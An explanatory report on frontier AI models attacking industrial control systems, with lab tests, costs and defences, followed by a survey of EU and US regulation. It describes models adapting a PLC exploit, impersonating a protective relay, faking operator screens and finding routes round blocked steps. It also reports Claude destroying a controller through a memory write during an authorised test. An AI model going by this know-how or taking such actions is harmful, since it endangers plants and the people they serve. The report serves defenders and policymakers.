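Dragos runs a competition in which teams solve puzzles about attacks on industrial systems. The October 2025 edition lasted 48 hours and drew more than 1,000 teams. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Alias Robotics, entered an AI system built mainly around the company's own language model. The system held first place between the seventh and eighth hours. It solved 32 of the 34 puzzles and finished sixth, although the team stopped it after 24 hours.

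People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave the system occasional guidance. It also used every official hint and lost points for doing so. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues calculate that it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams, but one of those five took more than 20 hours, which slowed the average. The fastest human team was only ten minutes behind the AI. The comparison also leaves out the points deducted for hints.

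Most of the challenges involved reading event logs, recorded network traffic or suspicious programs, as defenders do after an attack, and none required moving a machine. The result is good evidence that an AI system could analyse industrial data quickly in late 2025, but weak evidence that it could attack a plant. One of the two challenges it failed was worth 1,000 points and involved a program that only the top three human teams analysed successfully. Low-level code of this kind also caused most of the trouble in Forescout's test.

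### Adapting an exploit to a second controller

An exploit is code or input that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its designers never intended. Forescout had written one for a WAGO controller and wanted to know whether Claude could adapt it to a related model. The researchers gave Claude the exploit, a copy of the related model's built-in software, and a real controller to test on.

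The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first reported a different flaw, possibly a new one, which they set aside. In a later session it misread the software and produced an exploit that did not work. Making the controller run chosen code took much longer than crashing it, and Claude spent several sessions on false leads. The researchers then switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the relevant part of the software and helped it interpret the code. This final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in usage fees.

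Once that worked, Claude produced two payloads, the instructions that an exploit makes a device carry out, in 12 minutes. Both were harmless and only made the controller send a network message. The researchers then asked for a hidden program for controlling the device remotely. One attempt overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the controller.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have adapted the exploit faster and more cheaply without AI. The admission is more credible because Forescout sells industrial security and has little reason to play down the threat. The researchers also knew the flaw well because they had discovered it in earlier work. Someone without that background would have struggled to tell Claude which leads were false, so the test doesn't show what a novice could do.

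The cost is less reassuring because an exploit for one controller model and software version should work on every device with the same model and version. A cost of $535.74 spread over 1,000 exposed controllers is about 54 cents each, excluding the earlier sessions and the researchers' time.

Neither model was Anthropic's strongest by 1 September, when Jones (2026) covered the result in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which ranks models by their ability to attack office networks, placed Claude Mythos far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. By late October, Booz Allen (2026) had moved Claude Opus 5 into first place. One of these stronger models might need much less help in a repeat of Forescout's test.

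### From the perimeter to a robotic arm

In October 2026 Booz Allen published a test of frontier AI models against an entire industrial network, built in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The network imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models were given the network's address ranges but no engineering documents. They met all eight objectives. In the last test, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control and moved it.

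Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, gives the same headline figure as Pogorelec, just over 16 minutes from a breach of the perimeter to the control network. The figure comes from one run and measures entry to the control network, not physical damage. The test rules required the models to stop and get a person's approval before anything physical happened.

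In one test, a model found a protective relay, a device that trips circuit breakers when it detects an electrical fault. The relay was sending the same request every second and getting no answer. The model identified the relay as safety-critical and worked out how to impersonate the device that should have answered, which could have given the model control of the relay under the right conditions.

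Another model tried to take over the control-room screens. It first edited the wrong version of the display, saw no change, then found the live version and replaced the whole screen. It also found that one SCADA gateway had open, logged-in connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC the model had identified, so a single break-in reached them all. The model noted that it could command the controllers while showing operators false information.

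Firewalls, separate network zones and security software on the computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. When blocked, the models often found another way. The local setting is still encouraging, because it shows that an ordinary configuration choice at the machine can defeat a remote command even when an attacker has got far enough to send one.

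The eight-out-of-eight result counts objectives met at least once. A model that met an objective once in ten tries would score the same as one that met it every time, so an operator cannot read the result as a success rate.

In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete the industrial attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed the company attack in six of ten.

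At a success rate of three in ten, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success. In a real plant, the first failure might alert somebody, and AISI acknowledges that its simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Ordinary commands and altered memory

Forescout and Booz Allen mostly tested different skills. A PLC is built to accept commands such as "start the motor" or "change this value". Many older controllers do not check who is sending the command, or check only a default password. An attacker who can reach such a controller needs roughly a plant engineer's knowledge, much of which is in public manuals. The attacker can also easily tell whether a command worked, because the motor either starts or doesn't. Pogorelec reports that Booz Allen's models wrote some working exploits but mostly used the devices' own protocols and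 default passwords.

Taking over a controller's memory means making the device run code it was not meant to accept. The attacker has to know how that exact model arranges its memory, which the manufacturer seldom publishes. A small mistake crashes the device and leaves little evidence of the cause. Forescout's researchers had no source code and no tool for watching the controller's memory while it ran, so Claude had to infer what had happened mainly from when the device failed.

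The companies may also have used models of different strength, which could explain part of the gap. Booz Allen's separate ranking of models on an office network avoids this problem because each model attempted both kinds of task. Seventeen of 18 got into the network. But when the models had to find a subtle, previously unseen flaw in a large compiled program, only Anthropic's strongest models identified it, and only one of those analyzed it well enough to exploit it. The gap therefore remains when the same models attempt both tasks, although the best models are narrowing it.

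Ordinary commands already work well, but an attacker may still have a reason to target the controller's memory. The limits in the PLC's program, such as the 80% cap on the tank level, also apply to an attacker's commands. Code running inside the controller may be able to bypass those limits, although the waterworks' float switch would still work. In earlier research, Forescout used the original WAGO exploit in a scenario where an attacker overrode the safety system of a movable bridge.

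### What the testers sell

All three companies benefit if operators fear AI attackers. Alongside its September ranking, Booz Allen introduced Guile, a product meant to mislead and disrupt attacking AI agents. The company is also a large US government contractor, and in its report it urges the government to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence. Alias Robotics presents the competition as a case study for its own system.

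These interests do not make the results false, but some results are easier to check than others. Dragos kept the competition's scores, so Alias Robotics could exaggerate what its placing meant but not the placing itself. Forescout published its prompts, costs and failures in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt something similar. An operator reading about the Booz Allen test should want to know which models were used, how often each one failed, and whether anyone was responding to the alerts. The test's account of how the attacks worked deserves more confidence than its score, because default passwords and shared gateways are common weaknesses that an operator can look for in its own plant.

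In another commercial test, success rates varied widely between models. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that the security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in only 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name any of them. The plans were not tried on equipment, so a success means only that the steps fitted together on paper.

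A model's results also depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and feedback on its actions. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 when it worked alone. With an attack harness, a Claude Sonnet model rivalled the winner. Frenos used a fairly simple harness, and its co-founder Harry Thomas told Sabin that a better one could have helped the models. A poor laboratory score may therefore reflect the harness more than the model.

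### From the laboratory to a defended plant

An attack can look easier in a laboratory than it would be in a working plant. There may be no defenders to notice the attacker's mistakes, and testers may have authorised AI accounts that criminals cannot get. Booz Allen found that every leading American AI company it tested restricts autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack when Booz Allen did not have authorised accounts.

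That protection does not cover the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which runs on a user's own computer, where its developer cannot screen requests. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks. The best American model scored 86, and the best Chinese model in the previous edition scored 47. These scores come from tests on an office network, but attacks on plants often begin on one.

Real plants can also be easier targets than laboratories. A testbed has an accurate list of its devices, while a plant may have a forgotten modem, a controller that nobody has updated for 15 years, or a night shift with no security staff. Even a failed attack can do harm, because old equipment may stop working when it receives unexpected traffic. The tests therefore cannot give an operator the probability of a successful attack, but they are good reason to plan for an intruder who can learn an unfamiliar network within an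 hour.

### When a permitted action destroys equipment

Claude was following the researchers' instructions when it destroyed the WAGO controller. They had asked it to develop a more capable payload and allowed it to test its work on the device, and the destructive write was one of those tests. Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking a wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate danger than an agent deciding to attack one.

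A waterworks might ask an agent to find out why a pump controller keeps losing its connection. The agent would read the logs, change a setting and try again, as a programmer does with faulty software. On an office server, staff can usually undo a failed attempt by restoring a backup. But if the agent tries a firmware update meant for a slightly different controller, the device may never start again, and staff can't restore its program from a backup until someone replaces the hardware.

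Asking for approval at the start of such a job is not enough, since one of many test steps caused the damage. The operator should let the agent experiment only on a spare controller or a simulation, and have an engineer repeat the successful fix on the live controller. The agent's account should not have access to functions that rewrite firmware or permanent memory. If the controller has a physical switch that blocks programming, staff can leave it locked until the engineer is ready.

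An intruder who only wants to spy on a plant could break a controller while trying to install a hidden program. In Forescout's test, the controller crashed repeatedly before the exploit worked, so repeated restarts without an obvious cause deserve a security check as well as a maintenance visit. Staff who replace the device and throw the old one away may lose the best evidence of an attack.

### Ranking weaknesses by reach and physical effect

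Plants have more known weaknesses than they can fix during their few planned outages, and a common reason to postpone a fix has been that the flaw is hard to exploit. Alspach (2026) notes in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that the expertise and effort needed to attack OT have often discouraged hackers. After its bridge research, Forescout told organisations that such advanced attacks "should likely not be near the top of your priority list", but it now asks them to reconsider.

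An operator can rank weaknesses by who can reach them and what effect each could have on the process. The table ranks four weaknesses at the waterworks this way.

| Rank | Weakness | Difficulty for an attacker | Who can reach it | Worst physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared password on the SCADA gateway | Low | Anyone on the office network | Overflow or loss of pressure across the town |
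| 2 | Memory flaw in the tank's PLC | High | Anyone on the office network, through an unused file-transfer service | Overflow, with the PLC's own limits bypassed |
| 3 | The same flaw in a PLC at a remote well | High | Someone with a key to the cabinet | One well stops |
| 4 | Default password on a server for energy reports | Low | Anyone on the office network | None |

The tank's PLC comes second here, whereas a ranking by ease of attack would put both password problems first and leave the PLC for a later year. Patching it immediately might require an outage, but staff can instead switch off the unused file-transfer service, which makes the flaw much harder to reach. Forescout recommends disabling or restricting such services wherever possible.

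Reach includes equipment that an intruder can affect indirectly. If the energy-report server keeps a logged-in connection to the SCADA gateway, an intruder on that server can affect the pumps, so the server's default password belongs near the top of the list. Booz Allen's gateway, with 14 open connections, has the same problem on a larger scale. The waterworks could reduce the risk by giving the gateway read-only access to devices it only displays and by using separate gateways for separate parts of the process.

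Forescout keeps exploitability as a third factor. Evidence that attackers are using a flaw is a good reason to fix it sooner, but the lack of a public exploit should not push a reachable, dangerous flaw to the bottom of the list. When a supplier announces a flaw in one controller, the operator should also immediately check whether the supplier's other models contain the same component, because an exploit for one model can be adapted to another, as Forescout did with Claude's help.

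Memory attacks are still rare, so taking controllers off the open internet should come first.

### Rehearsing without the screens

An operator cannot count on stopping every intruder within 16 minutes, so staff need to know how to keep the process safe after one gets through. The usual drill is to work with blank screens. Booz Allen's test suggests a harder drill, in which the screens still work but show false values.

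Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. This work could give trainers realistic scenarios. For example, a trainer could tell a waterworks crew that the displayed tank level may be wrong, without saying whether it is. The crew would have to decide when to stop trusting the screen, send someone to read the gauge at the tank, and run the pump from its local panel. A detailed simulation would let them practise the dangerous parts without risking the town's water supply.

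The drill should also include replacing a failed controller. Staff would take a spare from the storeroom, load the approved program and test the alarms and limits, while a colleague records how long it takes. If the spare has the wrong firmware or only one employee knows the procedure, the operator will find out during the drill rather than during a real failure.

The length of manual-operation exercises also matters. Pogorelec mentions an attack that kept a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days, but few practitioners in the SANS survey were confident that they could run by hand for more than two days. A first exercise might cover one pumping station for a few hours. Later ones should run overnight and through a shift change, when tired staff have to hand over readings on paper and keep checking the chlorine.

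## What European and American rules require

European law requires some of the safeguards from the earlier cases, while American law leaves most of them to the operator. A water company that serves 200,000 people and uses three AI products illustrates the difference. The first product is an assistant in the company's security operations centre that reads alerts and can disconnect computers. The second monitors pressure in the water mains and stops a pump when it detects a dangerous surge. The third is a pump maker's remote diagnostic service that predicts bearing failures from vibration readings.

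### When a safety component is high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, one of its lists of such systems, includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

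The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for each sector. For water, they include an AI pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. The company's pressure monitor is therefore clearly high-risk. Having a person approve its decisions would not by itself change the classification.

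The draft guidelines add a condition that excludes many small utilities. A system is high-risk on this ground only if a national government has identified the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify these entities. The same pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at another. A supplier may not know which of its customers are critical entities, since that status can be confidential. The Commission suggests that a critical entity can require a compliant product in its purchase contract without giving the reason.

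The diagnostic service is harder to classify. The European Commission counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping the maintenance could lead directly to physical harm. But it excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. By that reasoning, the pump service is probably not high-risk if a separate vibration switch stops the pump whatever the service predicts. The company should record this reasoning and test the switch regularly, since both the pump's safety and the classification depend on the switch working.

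The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. The May draft predates the July amendment to the Act. The draft excludes AI that only optimises performance, but the amended Act includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that changes the company's tank levels to save electricity may therefore be high-risk if it could empty the town's tank, even though its supplier sells it as an energy saver.

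### The exemption for security tools

Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, says that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The Commission's draft applies this exclusion to tools that detect unauthorised access and to decoy systems that neutralise attacks in real time.

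This makes sense for an assistant that only reads logs and raises alerts. It is harder to defend for one that can disconnect an engineering workstation while staff are trying to keep a tank from running dry. That assistant's purpose is cybersecurity, but its mistakes can affect the water supply. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so a court might find that such an assistant meets the amended definition. The company can avoid most of this doubt, and the danger, by not giving the assistant permission to disconnect plant equipment.

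The word "solely" also matters for anomaly detectors like those researchers tested at the Singapore water treatment testbed. A detector sold solely to catch intruders would be exempt, but the same detector sold to notice dangerous tank levels could be high-risk, because the Commission's draft lists detecting abnormal behaviour in infrastructure as a possible safety function. A buyer should therefore check the intended purpose in the supplier's documents before relying on the detector for safety.

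### What the supplier and the operator must do

Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. For the pressure monitor, the provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of its training data, and design the product to keep logs and allow human oversight. The provider also needs technical documentation and a quality management system. Before selling the product, it must assess whether the product meets the requirements. For infrastructure systems, it does this without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must monitor the product's performance and report serious incidents.

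The water company is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the monitor, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the monitor is dangerous, it must stop using the monitor and inform the provider and the authorities.

An operator can unintentionally become a provider by changing an AI product's purpose. For example, a company that buys a leak detector sold for saving water and connects it to a pump as an emergency stop may take on the provider's duties. The original supplier must normally help with information and technical access, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Engineers should check for such a statement before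 they connect an AI product to equipment.

The Act also affects firms further up the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any firm that supplies AI models, tools or components for it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The European Union added breaches of this duty to the offences that can lead to fines. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A safety product could therefore include a component like LiteLLM, the free program that attackers compromised in March 2026, without such an agreement.

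### Article 15 on poisoning and evasion

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains. The article also names several of the attacks described in earlier sections. Where appropriate, a provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control

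- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which corrupts ready-made components used in training;
- evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

The article sets no pass mark and does not specify how many sensors a simulated attacker should control, how many rounds of poisoning a detector should survive, or whether the 12% recall in one of Erba and colleagues' tests would be acceptable. A provider could state its accuracy on clean data and argue that its defences are "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and call for closer alignment between the legal terms and machine learning research.

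Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised, can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date.

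Until a robustness standard exists, the water company should write its own test into the purchase contract. It could require the supplier to show how many dangerous surges the pressure monitor catches when an attacker controls one, two or five sensors, and to repeat the test after each retraining.

### The Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 and the Machinery Regulation

Three other EU laws cover some of what the AI Act leaves out. One of them, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, including software and connected equipment, regardless of the customer's size.

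Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must deliver security fixes separately from new features. They must also draw up an SBOM, but the law only obliges them to show it to authorities on request, so a customer who wants a copy needs a contract term that requires one.

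One part of the Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must also inform affected users, although the law sets no deadline in hours for doing so. These duties cover products sold in earlier years. They can also cover a manufacturer's cloud service if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions, as may be the case with the pump maker's diagnostics. A breach like the one at Salesloft would therefore probably oblige the pump maker to warn its customers.

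The Cyber Resilience Act is likely to treat the company's security assistant more strictly than the AI Act does. It classes intrusion detection systems and software that collects and analyses security logs as "important products", which need a more demanding assessment. That assessment covers the product's security but does not test whether a false note in a log can cause a language model to disconnect the wrong computer.

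The Network and Information Security Directive, known as NIS2, places duties on the water company itself. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as water and energy, and critical entities of any size. These organisations must manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and plan for incidents and for keeping services running, and their management must approve the measures. After a significant incident, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

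NIS2 applies whether or not the company's AI is high-risk, so it covers all three products. If an intruder used the pump maker's account to stop a pumping station, the company would have to report the disruption even if the AI had worked correctly. A permanent, unmonitored supplier connection would also be hard to justify under the directive, though it doesn't require the two-hour supervised sessions described earlier.

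The Machinery Regulation applies if the AI is a safety component of a machine, such as a learned emergency stop that a manufacturer sells with a pump. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. The Digital Omnibus took most of the AI rules for machinery out of the AI Act and left the Commission to add them to this regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational safety body, notes that harmonised machinery standards for AI do not yet exist but the general health and safety requirements apply in full.

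### Dates as of December 2026

The Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the starting dates of the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 or the Machinery Regulation. The table gives those dates as the EU adopted them.

| Law | Duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Measures to support staff knowledge of AI | Since 2 February 2025; softened in July 2026 |
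| AI Act | High-risk AI in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act | High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | All other duties | 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 | National laws in place | 17 October 2024; many countries were late |
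| Machinery Regulation | General requirements | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | New requirements for high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, nobody has to meet Article 15 for the pressure monitor. The AI Act already requires the company to help its staff understand the AI they use, but since the July amendment the company doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

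Older systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer, because the rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The European Union explains that selling one unit before that date protects later units of the same type and model. A supplier that sells its first pressure monitor in November 2027 could still sell the same design in 2035 without meeting Article 15. Neither the exemption nor its explanatory recital specifies whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

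Systems intended for public authorities lose this protection on 2 August 2030, which may affect a town-owned waterworks. A company buying a monitor in 2027 should ask for one that already meets the later rules, because the monitor may still be in use long after those rules apply.

### Binding duties in the United States

The clearest binding rules for American industrial operators are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for electricity reliability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards protect the bulk power system, meaning large power stations, high-voltage lines and the control centres that run them, and mostly exclude local distribution networks. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

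The standards regulate computer systems in general rather than AI, but they cover many of the same risks. At the more important sites, utilities have to

- route remote users through an intermediate computer and require a second login step;
- be able to see and end a supplier's remote session;
- record each system's approved software and authorise changes to it;
- consider supplier risks when they buy equipment and services.

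A newer standard, CIP-015, requires monitoring of traffic inside the most important control networks. The version approved in 2025 takes effect in stages from October 2028.

Frequent updates to an AI product are hard to manage under this system. If a supplier changed a detector's software several times a week, a covered utility would have to authorise and document every change. The standard on changes refers to software versions but does not mention model files, so a utility should agree with its auditor whether a newly trained model counts as a change.

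None of this applies to the water company. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated controls. They must also prepare an emergency response plan and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done both. The smallest systems covered had to certify their latest assessment by 30 June 2026. The law does not prescribe any particular security measure, so a company could note in its assessment that a pump controller is open to the internet, certify the assessment, and still leave the controller exposed.

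Most of the American documents in the earlier sections are advice, including the 2025 joint guidance on AI in OT, the advisory on Siemens controllers and NIST's guide to OT security. Voluntary documents can still have legal weight. KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026) suggests that regulators and others may use NIST's profile as a benchmark for whether an organisation took reasonable care.

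### NIST's profile and the three places where AI enters a plant

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote the preliminary draft of the Cyber SI Profile, then called the Cyber AI Profile, and NIST took comments on it from 16 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. Three online working sessions followed in April and May, and NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November. The preliminary draft remains the current version.

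The draft builds on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, which organises security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each function, the draft offers considerations and suggests priorities for its three areas, Secure, Defend and Thwart. Covington notes that the draft provides references rather than specific instructions for achieving the results.

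These three areas do not match the three places where AI enters a plant one for one.

| Where AI enters | Matching area in the profile | What needs separate attention |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools | Defend, and also Secure | Whether a response could disturb the physical process |
| Plant operations | Secure | Independent safeguards and manual operation |
| Suppliers | Secure, once the product is in use | Systems the operator cannot inspect or change |
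| Attackers | Thwart | Exposed equipment, whether or not the attacker uses AI |

The security assistant belongs in two areas because it defends the network and is itself a target. A company that put it only under Defend might measure how many intruders it catches and forget to test it with planted log entries. The profile makes securing a model the operator's task, but the model in the pump maker's service runs in the pump maker's cloud, so the water company has to turn the profile's considerations into questions for the supplier and limits on the connection.

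### The April 2026 guide on zero trust

Zero trust is an approach to security in which no user, device or program gains access just because it is already inside the network. The defender assumes that an intruder has got in, and checks each request according to who is asking, from where and at what risk. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA published on 29 April with four other US government departments and agencies, applies this approach to industrial plants. The guidance is voluntary. It is mainly for government systems, but WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance* (2026) passed it on to water utilities the next day.

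The agencies warn that a blanket application of office methods to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". A 20-year-old PLC can't check the identity of everyone who sends it a command, but the company can put that check on a jump host that sits in front of the PLC and approves each session. It can also divide the network so that a person or program with access to one pump can't reach the others.

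One of the guide's examples is Volt Typhoon, intruders whom US agencies link to the Chinese state. They stole credentials from Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts in many offices. If the plant and office share accounts, stolen credentials also give intruders access to the plant. The water company should therefore keep separate accounts for plant systems, including for its AI, because an agent that used one account for both office email and pump control would undo the separation.

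The guide has no chapter on AI, but its approach suits AI well because it does not depend on knowing whether a program can be trusted. The jump host can block a command that exceeds the security assistant's permissions, whether an attacker manipulated the model or the model made a mistake. Zero trust is weaker against harmful commands within those permissions, such as the set point of 79% in the earlier example, so the plant still needs independent safeguards.

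### What no rule covers

Even European rules leave gaps. No rule described here requires anyone to test a security assistant against prompt injection, although such an assistant may be able to stop a plant's computers. The AI Act would cover prompt injection only if the assistant were classified as high-risk.

The AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure also omits some dangerous plants. It covers the supply of gas but not oil, and it leaves out chemical works and factories. A chemical plant's AI safety component might come under the Machinery Regulation or another product law. If it does not, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply, even if the chemicals could kill people in the nearest town.

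The rules also leave a gap on manual operation. NIS2 requires continuity plans and the American water law requires an emergency plan, but neither specifies how long a plant must be able to run by hand. A plan on paper could satisfy either law even if no one has shown that the night shift can carry it out.

American water law does not require utilities to remove controllers from the open internet, replace default passwords or close forgotten supplier connections. These basic measures reduce what an attacker's AI can find.

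### Binding deadlines and small utilities

The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* on 17 November 2026, with 18 recommendations for American policymakers. The IT Nerd reports that the recommendations include stronger requirements for suppliers to build security into their products, protection for old systems that nobody can patch, and more money for operators with few resources. The coalition also wants policymakers to prioritize resilience and strengthen cooperation between AI developers, government agencies and operators. To support its point about resilience, it cites the SANS survey, in which only 15% of respondents said they could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours.

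The coalition is an industry group founded by Claroty, Forescout, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, which sell OT equipment or security products, so public money for utilities could become revenue for its members. But it also asks for tougher requirements on suppliers, which could cost some members money.

Booz Allen goes further and wants enforceable deadlines in each sector for operators to show they are ready for AI-enabled attacks, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. Booz Allen would probably benefit from such a rule, but voluntary advice has not been enough. Agencies have told utilities for years to take controllers off the internet, yet attackers still found exposed ones in at least seven states in 2026. A utility that delays also puts people with no other source of water at risk.

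The case against deadlines is mainly about money and staff. Suppose a new rule costs every utility $60,000 a year for monitoring, tests and paperwork. That is 50 cents per connection for a city system with 120,000 customer connections, but $50 per connection for a town with 1,200. The town may also have no security staff, and its only engineer would have to prepare the evidence instead of maintaining the pumps. John Strand's objection about old equipment also applies, since a utility may be unable to do what a deadline requires safely.

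The EPA has already faced this opposition. In March 2023 it told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, supported by water industry associations that objected to the cost and to the way the EPA had imposed the duty. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. A new deadline would be harder to challenge in court if Congress made it law.

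Such a law could treat cheap measures differently from expensive ones. It could give every utility, say, six months to find its exposed controllers, change default passwords and list its suppliers' connections, with free help for small towns. A rule on continuous monitoring could apply to large systems first and to small ones only once they have funding. Where old equipment makes a measure unsafe, the utility could propose another safeguard, such as a float switch or a locked modem, and show an inspector that it works. Duties on manufacturers, like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, would also spread the cost across many customers, though they would do little for a controller that a town installed in 2008.
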